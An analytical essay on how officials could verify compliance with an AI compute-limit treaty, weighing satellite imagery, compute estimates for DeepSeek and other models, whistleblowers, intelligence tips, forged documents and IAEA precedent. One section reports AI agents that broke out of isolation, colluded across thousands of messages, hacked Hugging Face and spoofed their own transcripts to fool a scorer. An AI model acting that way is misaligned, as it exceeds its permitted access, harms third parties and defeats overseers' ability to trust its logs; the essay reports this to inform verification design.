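Satellite images can test a report of a hidden site with 100,000 chips well, especially if the source gives a location. Finding cooling equipment of the right size there would support the report. An empty field or an ordinary warehouse would count heavily against it, because nobody can run 100,000 chips without removing the heat. For a report of 1,000 chips in an office building, an analyst would expect to see nothing unusual whether or not the report was true, so the images would have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate.

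The engineer's hall, at about 16 megawatts, falls in between. An analyst with the address can check whether the building has enough cooling and backup power for 10,000 chips. If it does, the engineer's account becomes somewhat more likely, though many declared or non-AI data centres would look the same. Without the address, a satellite search would probably not find the hall.

Satellite images can also help check the dates a source gives. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and archived images record the stages of construction. If a source says that a run began in March and the building had no roof until June, the source is wrong about the date or the place. The Federation of American Scientists used the same method to check commercial announcements for two data centres, one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and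 one in Memphis belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI. It found inconsistencies and concluded that nobody should rely on company publications, permits or official timelines alone.

Satellites can't show whether a visible site has carried out a particular training run. A 50-megawatt site could pass the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day, and the site would look the same from above before, during and afterwards. That limit is far below the scale at which satellites are most useful. They would be more useful with a limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, because a 50-megawatt site would need about 15 months to reach it, and a site that could reach it sooner would be larger and easier to see. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit for other reasons, mainly that nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities. Dispersing the computing weakens all of these physical signs,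 which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on detecting secret data centres.

In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are difficult to determine from the images. The Federation of American Scientists replied that images can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Epoch AI's more recent work suggests that Heim and Pilz were too pessimistic about power and mostly right about chips.

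### How accurate the outside estimates are

When Epoch AI's analysts have no direct figure for a site's power, they estimate it from its cooling equipment. They identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and work out each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At one Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit for the building converts to about 212 megawatts.

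Most estimates are less exact. According to Epoch AI, an estimate of the power reaching the computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Product specifications suggest that Epoch's cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two, although its analysts haven't seen an error that large in practice. Where they could compare the model with reference data, its predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The model is probably less accurate than that range suggests, because they had adjusted it using the same data.

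Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. When the analysts first applied their cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The analysts caught the error because the estimate was unrealistic for a building of that size. An error that doubled the figure but left it plausible would have been harder to notice.

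A second kind of evidence can corroborate an estimate. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power capacity of each building at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from counting cooling equipment or chips. A mistake in counting cooling equipment wouldn't affect the reported figures, so agreement between the two corroborates the estimate.

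Estimating computing capacity from power adds more uncertainty, since analysts usually have to infer the type of chip from what the owner is likely to have bought. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, China, has 170 megawatts of power for computing equipment and as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s, assuming it uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips. The same amount of power would support well over 100,000 actual H100s. Epoch AI also mentions a report that the campus could grow to as many as 50 buildings, but labels that phase unconfirmed.

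Even an uncertain estimate like this can show whether a site could exceed a compute limit. A factor of 1.4 in either direction puts Horinger's power between about 120 and 240 megawatts. At either end, the site could pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP within a day if Huawei devoted all of it to one model. Epoch AI puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the largest site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which implies that Colossus 2 could pass the limit in less than an hour. Disputes about a large data centre will therefore be about what the owner did with it, rather than whether it could exceed the limit. Epoch AI often can't establish who is using a site, let alone for what. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, and often keep secret which sites they use and how much of each.

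The database is also far from complete. Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Most of the listed sites are in the United States. A Chinese or Indian data centre's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that it was hidden, because roughly half of all AI compute is missing too.

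### What DeepSeek's numbers could and could not prove

The case of the Chinese company DeepSeek suggests how an argument over hidden compute might go. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model using 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made to comply with American export rules. At $2 per GPU hour, that comes to about $5.6 million. When the company became famous in January 2025, the figure struck many people as too low for a model that seemed to match the best American ones. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), an academic paper that uses V3 as a case study, notes that some people doubted whether the company's training numbers were reliable.

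Part of the claim can be checked with arithmetic. Engineers estimate the size of a training run with a standard approximation:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that make up the training text. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but its "mixture of experts" design activates only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek said that it used 14.8 trillion tokens, so the run comes to 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

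The stated 2.788 million chip-hours are about 10^10 chip-seconds. Each chip must then have performed about 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which is a third of an H100's peak of 10^15. H800s compute as fast as H100s and differ in having slower connections, so this is an ordinary speed for a large training run. (DeepSeek did some of the work in a less precise number format in which the chips' peak is about twice as high, and measured against that peak the speed is lower still.)

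The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3. That version uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, also eleven times as much as V3. Both companies' chips therefore worked at about the same speed, 3.3 × 10^14 FLOP per second. V3 took fewer chip-hours because its design needed less computation per token, so DeepSeek's claim doesn't depend on implausibly fast chips.

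This shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true. Anyone can check the number of parameters, because DeepSeek published the model, but the token count and the chip-hours both come from the company. If the true values of both were twice what it reported, the calculation would have come out the same. The check can still expose false figures that imply an impossible chip speed. If DeepSeek had claimed only 200,000 chip-hours, each chip would have had to perform 4.6 × 10^15 FLOP per second, more than twice its peak even in the faster format.

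The best-known challenge to the claim of cheap training came from SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared the 50,000 chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that had founded it. The report put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the $5.6 million.

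The two estimates can both be right because they measure different things. SemiAnalysis estimated how many chips DeepSeek could use, while DeepSeek reported how long some chips had worked on one model. Fifty thousand chips provide 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3 would have taken 0.6% of that. The 10,000 H800s alone could have finished the run in 12 days. Patel and colleagues say that the chips were also used for trading, research, other training and serving users. They add that the $6 million figure covers only chip time for the run and leaves out research, failed experiments, staff and the price of the hardware. A company could therefore report such a figure even if its fleet were worth over a billion dollars.

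Patel and colleagues' case is weaker where they discuss R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. The R1 paper doesn't give the amount of compute, and they infer that DeepSeek left it out because the figure would have revealed a larger stock of chips. That is possible, but companies often omit such figures for other reasons, so the omission is poor evidence for any particular number of chips.

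In a dispute under the MIRI draft, an accuser couldn't prove that V3 was secretly a much bigger run by citing the 50,000 chips alone, because their existence doesn't show how DeepSeek used them. The accuser wouldn't need to prove this anyway, since the run that DeepSeek openly described used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the draft's limit. If the 50,000 chips were in unmonitored halls, SemiAnalysis's estimate would be directly relevant to the hardware rule, whatever DeepSeek had trained. Officials would still want to know where the estimate came from, since much of the supporting model is behind a paywall.

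### What is known about the models of 2026

The next argument about DeepSeek was over which chips it used. When it released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, the company said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on Ascend chips. In July, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors spread online. In it, Liang reportedly said the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newest generation.

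Nobody seems to have authenticated the transcript publicly. According to Cunningham, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek had paused another funding round and that Liang was frustrated at the leak, which suggests the transcript was real. But even an authentic transcript wouldn't show whether DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei chips from the start. Cunningham estimates that customer demand for DeepSeek's models was 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, and that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically handle 11 to 17 trillion a day if they mostly ran the smaller version of V4, or about 3 to 5 trillion with the larger one. Serving users could therefore occupy much of the fleet. Cunningham concludes that the chips could plausibly have handled that work and much of V4's later training, but that the evidence doesn't show where DeepSeek carried out pre-training, the first and most expensive stage.

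Reuters's word "some" fits either account. A verification body would often face this problem, because a source who truthfully says that chips were "used for training" may be describing a small fraction of the work.

The Chinese delivery company Meituan disclosed enough about its LongCat 2.0 model to allow a fuller check. It said that it had trained the model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 35 trillion tokens with over 50,000 Chinese-made chips. Only about 48 billion of the parameters are active for a typical token, so the formula gives about 10^25 FLOP. Anyone who used the total number of parameters instead would get 3.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and would accuse Meituan of a run 33 times larger than the one it described.

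Cunningham then worked out which chips Meituan had probably used. Meituan had said each chip had less memory than an H800, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests it used the older Ascend 910B or something similar. On that assumption, 50,000 chips would have needed about 33 days. The account is feasible and consistent, but as with V3, most of the inputs come from the developer. Meituan has not disclosed how long the run took or how efficiently the chips worked, and those figures would allow a stronger test.

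When a developer discloses less, analysts have to estimate the missing numbers. The Chinese company Moonshot has said that its Kimi K3 model uses 104 billion active parameters per token but not how much text it trained on. Cunningham used LongCat's figure of 35 trillion tokens and estimated about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP (the formula alone gives 2.2 × 10^25). If the true figure were 20 trillion or 60 trillion tokens, the result would be 1.2 or 3.7 × 10^25. An official could rely on this estimate to judge whether the run exceeded a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because even the lowest of these figures is 12 times that, but not to determine the run's size within a factor of two.

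There seems to be no comparable public estimate of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026, whose developers sell access but don't publish the parameters. To make one, analysts would need the number of active parameters and the amount of training data, and developers generally keep both secret. Analysts could instead try to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran, but outsiders rarely know which sites a company rented, for how long, or how much of that time went to one model. The power and capacity of the largest data centres are now publicly known to within a factor of about two, but officials would still need an insider, a document or an inspection to learn the size of a closed training run.

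## Whistleblowers, intelligence services, rivals and outside analysts as sources

The earlier calculations assumed a likelihood ratio of 20 for the engineer's report. Officials can make a better estimate by asking the same four questions about any source: what access it had, what it gains if they believe it, whether anyone else can check its claims, and what it risks by speaking.

A source with good access is more likely to notice a real violation and less likely to mistake an innocent delivery for one. A source that gains from being believed is more likely to accuse an innocent site, and one that expects officials to check its claims has less reason to invent them. Risk to the source is the easiest of these four factors to misread. It adds credibility only if it deters liars more than honest people, yet people tend to trust a witness who has sacrificed her career. If an engineer would lose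 her job for speaking out whether or not she is right, the threat may reduce true and false reports in the same proportion, which would make the remaining reports no more credible.

### Whistleblowers

Many people could witness a large violation. Baker and colleagues counted 287 credited contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who build the data centers, deliver the chips and pay the electricity bills, any of whom might know about undeclared compute. The number of witnesses may fall as AI systems take over engineering work, though people will probably still be needed to build and maintain the data centers.

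A witness may not realise that she has seen a violation. A technician who knows that her hall contains 10,000 chips can't tell that anything is wrong unless she also knows that her employer declared 4,000. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees use a supervised computer to read the declarations relevant to their work. Representatives of the company and the verification body would both be in the room, with the screen facing away from them so that the body wouldn't see the company's secrets and the company wouldn't see what the employee was reading.

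She also needs a safe way to report. Encryption and anonymous browsing don't help someone whose computer the state has already compromised, or who has a camera over her desk. Baker and colleagues propose that all relevant employees regularly visit a building secured by the verification body, and that every visit last the same time, so the employer can't tell who talked. A company could leave its best-informed staff off the list, but the employees it did send might report that.

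Article X of the MIRI draft would protect whistleblowers who come forward in good faith, whether they are employees, contractors, officials, suppliers or researchers. It also covers relatives and associates who help them or are in danger because of them. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, and non-disclosure agreements could not block a protected report. Governments would also have to offer asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit. Scher and colleagues included these terms because nuclear safeguards have no equivalent, which leaves nuclear informants dependent on their own countries' laws for protection. They concede that refugee law may need amending before reporting on AI clearly counts as grounds for asylum.

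The draft requires the engineer to report in good faith and also requires her information to be credible, but an honest person can be wrong. If officials want to hear from people who saw only the crates or only the invoice, they would do better to protect anyone who reasonably believed what they reported, and check later whether it was true.

### Paying for information

The draft mentions "incentives" for whistleblowers but doesn't specify any. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues consider paying people whose reports prove legitimate, but note that governments may see this as paying citizens to betray their own countries. Payment would also make it easy for the accused government to claim that a rival had bribed the witness.

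The case for paying whistleblowers comes largely from financial regulation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the fines that their tips help it collect, and Baker and colleagues put its awards for 2023 at $600 million. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can't fine anyone, so governments, possibly including rivals of the accused, would have to fund the awards.

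Rewards may also attract false reports. In the earlier example, employees reported 40% of the sites with hidden runs and 2% of the innocent ones, so the body received 20 true reports and 199 false ones. If rewards raised those rates to 80% and 8%, the body would receive 40 true reports and 796 false ones. It would learn of twice as many violations, but the share of reports that were true would fall from 9% to less than 5%.

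Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when someone can independently confirm the allegation. If that rule limited false reports to 3% of innocent sites, there would be about 299 false reports alongside the 40 true ones. That would make 12% of reports true, a higher share than without rewards. These figures are also invented, and the rule wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since a guesser loses nothing by being wrong. But a reward that depends on confirmation seems much easier to defend than one for coming forward.

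### A protected name in an unfiltered file

Article X's protection of whistleblowers' identities conflicts with the technical body's duty to give the United States and China "all information it receives". The body may disclose an identity only when "strictly necessary" and with protective measures in place, and unauthorised disclosure violates the agreement.

If the engineer works in either country, it is hard to see how the staff could obey both provisions. They might argue that disclosure is "strictly necessary" because the treaty requires it, but then the protection would fail in the two countries that do most frontier AI development. Or they might treat her identity as exempt from the duty to share. This reading is more humane, but nothing in the text establishes it, and a government that wanted the name could cite the word "all".

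Reporting anonymously partly protects a whistleblower, because the body can't pass on a name it never had. However, officials can't easily judge her access or ask her follow-up questions. The content of the report may also identify her. If she photographed server racks on a night when 12 people were in the building, her government could narrow its search to them.

The parallel treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website keeps the whistleblower protections, and its Article X has no clause giving the two governments access to everything. But Scher and colleagues expect both governments to insist on verifying compliance themselves, and neither would want the other's officials in the technical body deciding what it could see. Both might accept a narrower exception to full access. The staff could withhold a whistleblower's name and any identifying details, under the same rule for both countries,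 and record each omission for an auditor to examine. The governments would still receive the allegation and would know that something had been withheld.

### Intelligence services

An intelligence service may have the best access of any source, through satellites, intercepted messages and agents inside the site. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how nuclear inspectors looking for secret facilities rely partly on voluntary tips from national agencies. These agencies choose what to hand over, and they work for governments that have their own views of the accused.

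An intelligence service can mislead an international body without forging anything, by sharing only the observations that look suspicious. Suppose each observation of an innocent site, such as an image or a customs entry, has an independent 10% chance of looking suspicious. If the service makes two observations, both will look suspicious at 1% of innocent sites. If it makes 20, at least two will look suspicious at about 61% of innocent sites. In either case, the body would receive two authentic items and couldn't tell from them how many others the service had left out.

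When an intelligence service shares evidence, officials should ask how many observations it made and what the ones it didn't share showed. They could also request every image of a site taken between two dates, rather than one selected image. The service might refuse, since a complete series would reveal how often its satellites pass and what they can't see. Commercial imagery can fill some of the gap, but no comparable source exists for intercepted conversations.

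Services also have a legitimate reason to withhold their methods. If a phrase in a report could only have come from one meeting, the accused government can work out who was there. The body may get a conclusion without the evidence for it, and be unable to tell whether two services relied on the same informant. Sharing little evidence doesn't prove that a service has a weak case, because its strongest evidence may be the most dangerous to share. But officials can't count evidence they haven't seen, or any government could strengthen its accusation by saying that the proof was secret.

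The duty to share everything with Washington and Beijing makes this worse. Under the third-party rule used by intelligence services, the recipient of shared information can't pass it on without the original owner's permission. Scher and colleagues mention the rule as a model for protecting secrets, and say the body must convince services that sharing poses minimal risk to their methods. But if Britain sent the body a report from an agent in a Chinese data centre, the draft would require the body to give it to China. Britain would probably tell the United States privately or keep quiet.

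Countries without strong intelligence services would depend on those that have them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a third country could rely on the United States to detect and act on Chinese violations, and on China to do the same for American ones, because each has an interest in doing so. This is plausible for a large violation by a rival, but less reassuring when the violator is an American ally, or when Washington and Beijing have each found something and agreed to keep quiet. A state that wants to catch violations also doesn't necessarily want to describe them accurately. A smaller state could reasonably treat an American accusation as a reason to look further, while asking for evidence that its own experts could examine.

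### Rivals and commercial analysts

A company that competes for the same chips, engineers and customers may notice that a rival's orders don't match the data halls the rival has declared. But the company also gains if inspectors disrupt the rival's work, which weakens its accusation as evidence.

But a motive alone can't make a claim false. It may even lead to more true reports, since a company that would profit from exposing a violation has a reason to search for one. Few sources are disinterested, so officials who dismissed everyone with an interest in the outcome would have almost no sources left. The engineer may have lost a promotion, and the accused government gains if officials believe its denial.

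A rival's accusation is more credible if it includes details that would be hard to produce if the accusation were false. Any company can say that a competitor is cheating. If it also gives the address of a hall and the serial numbers of the chips inside, an official can ask the manufacturer where it shipped them. The manufacturer's answer is evidence whatever the accuser's motives were. Officials should still ask how the accuser chose those serial numbers, because it may have left out others that don't support its claim, just as an intelligence service may share only the images that support its own.

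Commercial analysts usually work from public records, satellite images and industry contacts, and they sell their findings. A dramatic estimate attracts subscribers, and some clients may trade shares on it. But an analyst who is often wrong may lose customers, a risk that a company making a single accusation against a rival doesn't face. Analysts also differ in how much they let others check. When they publish their method and margin of error, an official can find the step that might be wrong. The official may have only the firm's reputation to go on if the estimate is paywalled, like the one of DeepSeek's chips.

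Political motives can affect analysts too. An institute that favours export controls may look harder for smuggled chips than for evidence that the controls work. Officials can partly correct for this by asking what the institute would have published if it had found nothing.

### Investigators admitted by the company

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

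The three investigators had more access than any satellite analyst could get. They spent six days at OpenAI, questioned nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the published report. It also agreed with the investigators on the seven questions they would examine, one of which it had asked them to add. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

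The investigators couldn't run the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had also closed off from its own researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly. The agreement left out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of the company's own inquiry. It also left out similar behaviour in training since May, and the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period under review as 7 to 13 July. According to Wijk and colleagues it began on 26 June, but nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later.)

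At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196. It selected these with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. To test whether the collection was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

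A verification body could use this check on records from an accused company, for example by picking deliveries at random from a supplier's ledger and looking for them in the company's inventory. The check works best when the two sets of records come from different sources. OpenAI supplied both sets that Wijk and colleagues compared, so their check was better suited to finding careless omissions than coordinated ones.

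There was far too much text for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself driven about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that took them some time to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with an innocent description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model deliberately misled them.

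The investigators also acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls in drafting and editing, although they stand by their conclusions. A LessWrong commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could redact it and METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

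OpenAI's control over the text casts more doubt on what the report leaves out than on what it includes. OpenAI had little reason to want exaggerated claims about hundreds of its agents attacking another company, so its control doesn't make those findings less believable. But readers can't infer that nothing was wrong in the areas OpenAI kept out of scope. The investigators reduced this problem by securing the right to describe the terms of their access, and by stating at the start of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they said so. One of the redactions they marked concerns how the main model was trained and used, which a body enforcing a limit on training would want to know.

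OpenAI's own account is only partly independent of METR and Redwood's assessment. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, that assessment informed the company's analysis, and the investigators had relied on OpenAI's data. Agreement between the two reports is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two outsiders with separate access.

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company with something to hide can decline to invite outside investigators, so a treaty could go further by making access compulsory and letting the verification body set the dates and questions.

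### Fabricated documents and false logs

Generative AI has made it easy to fake an invoice, a photograph of server racks or a year of internal emails. As convincing documents that falsely implicate innocent sites become more common, each document is weaker evidence unless officials can check it. The accused can also dismiss real documents as AI-made, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend.

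Software that claims to detect AI-written text is a poor solution. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023. By the company's figures, the detector recognised 26% of AI-written samples and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, so it was about three times as likely to flag AI text as human text. In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, about 61% of essays that non-native speakers had written for an English exam. An engineer reporting in her second language could easily be wrongly flagged too. Both the detectors and the models have changed since then, so officials would need error rates for current tools on the kind of document they are assessing.

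Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not establish whether a report is true. An honest whistleblower might use a chatbot to translate an accurate report, or to disguise a writing style that her manager would recognise.

Provenance records document where a genuine file came from. Under the Content Credentials standard, a camera or program can attach a cryptographically signed record of how it created a file and what edits followed. If somebody alters the file afterwards, it no longer matches the signature. A valid record can show that a particular camera took a photograph, but not that boxes in the picture contained chips, and someone could also photograph a screen showing a fake image. A missing record means little, because many devices don't create one and many websites strip it out. The record can also endanger a source by identifying her device or when she took the picture,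 but deleting it removes this evidence that the image is authentic.

Records held by other people are usually a better test of a document than its own contents. Someone who forges an invoice can choose every word on it, but can't easily change the manufacturer's sales ledger, the shipping company's manifest and the bank's payment records to match.

The Hugging Face incident also showed that a computer log can be false without any human having forged it. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, and they developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found such false entries in 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total. All were small, obvious experiments, though the investigators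 accept that they could have missed subtler ones.

Where AI agents help to run the training, they could alter the logs. An engineer could then give officials an exact copy of a log from her employer's system and still misinform them about what the machines did. Officials should compare such logs with measurements that the agents couldn't alter, such as readings from a separate power meter.

### What the accused party may see

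An accused government can't answer a charge that it has "undeclared chips somewhere" without a place, a date and some idea of the evidence. It also often knows the innocent explanation, perhaps that a subsidiary declared a data hall under another name, so hearing its reply makes the body's decision more accurate as well as fairer. But each detail in the charge helps the government identify the source. If 300 people worked at the hall and only three saw the purchase order, quoting the order reduces the suspects to three.

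Under Article X of the MIRI draft, the United States or China receives the whole file if it is accused, but neither Article X nor Article XI specifies how much of the evidence an accused country such as France may see. The two countries best able to retaliate against a source would therefore know the most about the source.

As a partial remedy, the staff could give the accused a summary that includes the location, the approximate date and the rule it may have broken, but leaves out how they know. If they can still reach the engineer, they should show her the draft first, because she knows best which details only she could have supplied. A good summary lets the accused respond to the facts but not argue that the source has a grudge or was never in the building, so the staff have to investigate those possibilities themselves.

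Another option is to let a small group of cleared people see everything. British courts have used a version of this in some national-security cases since the late 1990s. A security-cleared lawyer, known as a special advocate, sees the secret evidence and argues for the person it concerns, but generally can't discuss the case with that person afterwards without permission. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the state must still tell detainees enough about the allegations for them to instruct the advocate effectively, so using an advocate doesn't remove the need for a summary.

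An international panel would be harder to staff, because members acceptable to the accused state might report back to it. The draft already requires both the accused and the accuser to approve the members of an inspection team. Applying the same rule to a panel that reads whistleblower files would reassure the accused but frighten the whistleblowers. Members from countries with no stake in the case might be a compromise, if they could keep secrets from governments much more powerful than their own.

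The most promising remedy is to treat the tip as a lead and look for evidence that the body can show openly. Analysts can use the address the engineer gave to decide which building to examine and which customs records to request. If those records show 10,000 chips going to an undeclared hall, the accused can respond to them without learning about her. This won't always work, since outsiders may find little evidence of a small hall. The accused may also ask why anyone looked at that building, so the body should routinely check other sites too. Then a request won't automatically suggest that someone talked.

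Hiding the tip also makes the case look weaker than it is. If the customs records are as strong as the engineer's report and independent of it, then on the earlier figures, staff who know about both should put the chance of a violation at 67%, while Council members who see only the records should put it at 9%. A panel with security clearance could narrow the gap by confirming that a second report exists and has a separate origin, and by saying roughly how strong it is. Council members would then have to decide how far to trust the panel, and any member from the accused state would probably want to see more.

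## How the IAEA has judged information from others

For more than three decades, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been deciding whether to believe reports of hidden nuclear programmes. Its inspectors check that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its material and lets the Agency verify the declaration. Until 1991, inspectors concentrated on declared sites. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War that year, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found a large undeclared weapons programme in the country, even though the Agency had been inspecting its declared sites for years.

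Inspectors found much of Iraq's nuclear programme because other governments told them where to look. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020), by two Russian diplomats writing in a personal capacity, reports that Hans Blix, then the Agency's director general, told its Board of Governors that December that outside information about sites had been decisive. He said an agency relying only on Baghdad's word would have been a "paper tiger". He wanted the Agency to accept information from anyone, including journalists and intelligence services. He granted that suppliers might have ulterior motives, but thought that ignoring them would be a bigger mistake than trusting them unconditionally, since official declarations can also be false. He proposed that two specialists, reporting directly to him, receive the information and recommend whether to use it. The Agency could then begin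 by asking the accused state for an explanation.

Western governments supported Blix. The Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, objected that the Agency would become another Interpol, working from the files of national intelligence services, and that Iraq's cheating was no reason to distrust everyone else. In February 1992 the Board compromised. It affirmed that the Agency could obtain additional information and visit additional locations, and that it should check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. But the Board didn't act on Blix's call for members to hand over what they knew about each other's violations, so no state had to supply the outside information that the Agency could now use. Maslov and Ustinov add that the reforms of the 1990s never settled how the Agency should receive and process such information.

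### Three streams of information

The Agency sorts its information into three streams, according to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014). One comes from the state itself and another from the Agency's own inspections and analysis. The last contains everything else, including open sources such as scientific papers, trade data and satellite images. It also contains what the Agency calls third-party information, which a state, organisation or individual volunteers about another state. (This is a narrower use of the term than the one in earlier sections, which also covers newspapers and commercial analysts.)

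The IAEA receives far more of some kinds of information than others. In 2014 it was receiving about 700,000 entries a year in states' accounts of their nuclear material, but only about 150 reports a year of attempted nuclear purchases that suppliers had refused. Third-party information is still "a very small part" of what it holds, according to the IAEA's *Information collection and evaluation*. A new AI body would at first have no comparable accounts from states, so third-party reports would probably make up a much larger share of its evidence.

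Krawec (2026) argues in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that the system works because staff compare its streams of information with each other. For example, some radiotherapy machines use depleted uranium as shielding, so the Agency can compare a state's declared stock of depleted uranium with a directory of radiotherapy centres.

Krawec also describes the Open Source Information System, the Agency's database for open sources. Software searches the web for keywords about nuclear materials and technology, and twice a day it adds news reports, government publications, journal articles, social media posts, photographs and videos. It tags each entry with the country, the facility, the publisher and the relevant stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, and a machine-learning system predicts how relevant the entry is to safeguards. Analysts then confirm or discard each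 entry and correct the tags. Each analyst covers a set of countries and spends five minutes to an hour a day on this. The Agency uses the confirmed entries in its yearly review of each state.

Krawec proposes a similar public database for AI, with news of model releases, patents, corporate disclosures and chip shipments. She rates it as highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company. The database seems useful for finding leads, but it could mislead analysts about how well supported a claim is. None of the tags she lists records whether two entries share an original source, so ten articles about one leaked memo would appear as ten entries. Analysts could fix this by adding a field for the earliest known source of each claim. Because the database would be public, anyone who planted a story could also check whether it had been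 included.

IAEA staff who review an open-source article ask whether the source is credible, whether the technical content is accurate and whether the subject matters for safeguards. They go further only if the subject matters, and then decide whether to write to the state, inspect a site or do something else. A group of specialists for each state then considers all the information together, and several layers of managers and reviewers check the group's report. When third-party information raises a concern, the IAEA always approaches the state first, and in most cases it can then resolve the matter. The IAEA told its members that some third-party information had proved accurate and some had turned out to be "lacking in credibility". It didn't say how much fell into each group, or how much corroboration its staff want before they ask for an inspection.

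### North Korea and the satellite images

The Agency's first major test after Iraq came in North Korea. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors could check the date because one isotope of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium at a known rate. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The Agency's samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions between 1989 and 1991.

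American satellites had meanwhile photographed two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that looked like stores for the waste from this work. If inspectors could sample the waste, they could estimate how much plutonium North Korea really had. In February 1993 the Agency's staff, known as the Secretariat, presented the images to the Board in a closed session. The images appeared to show that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites.

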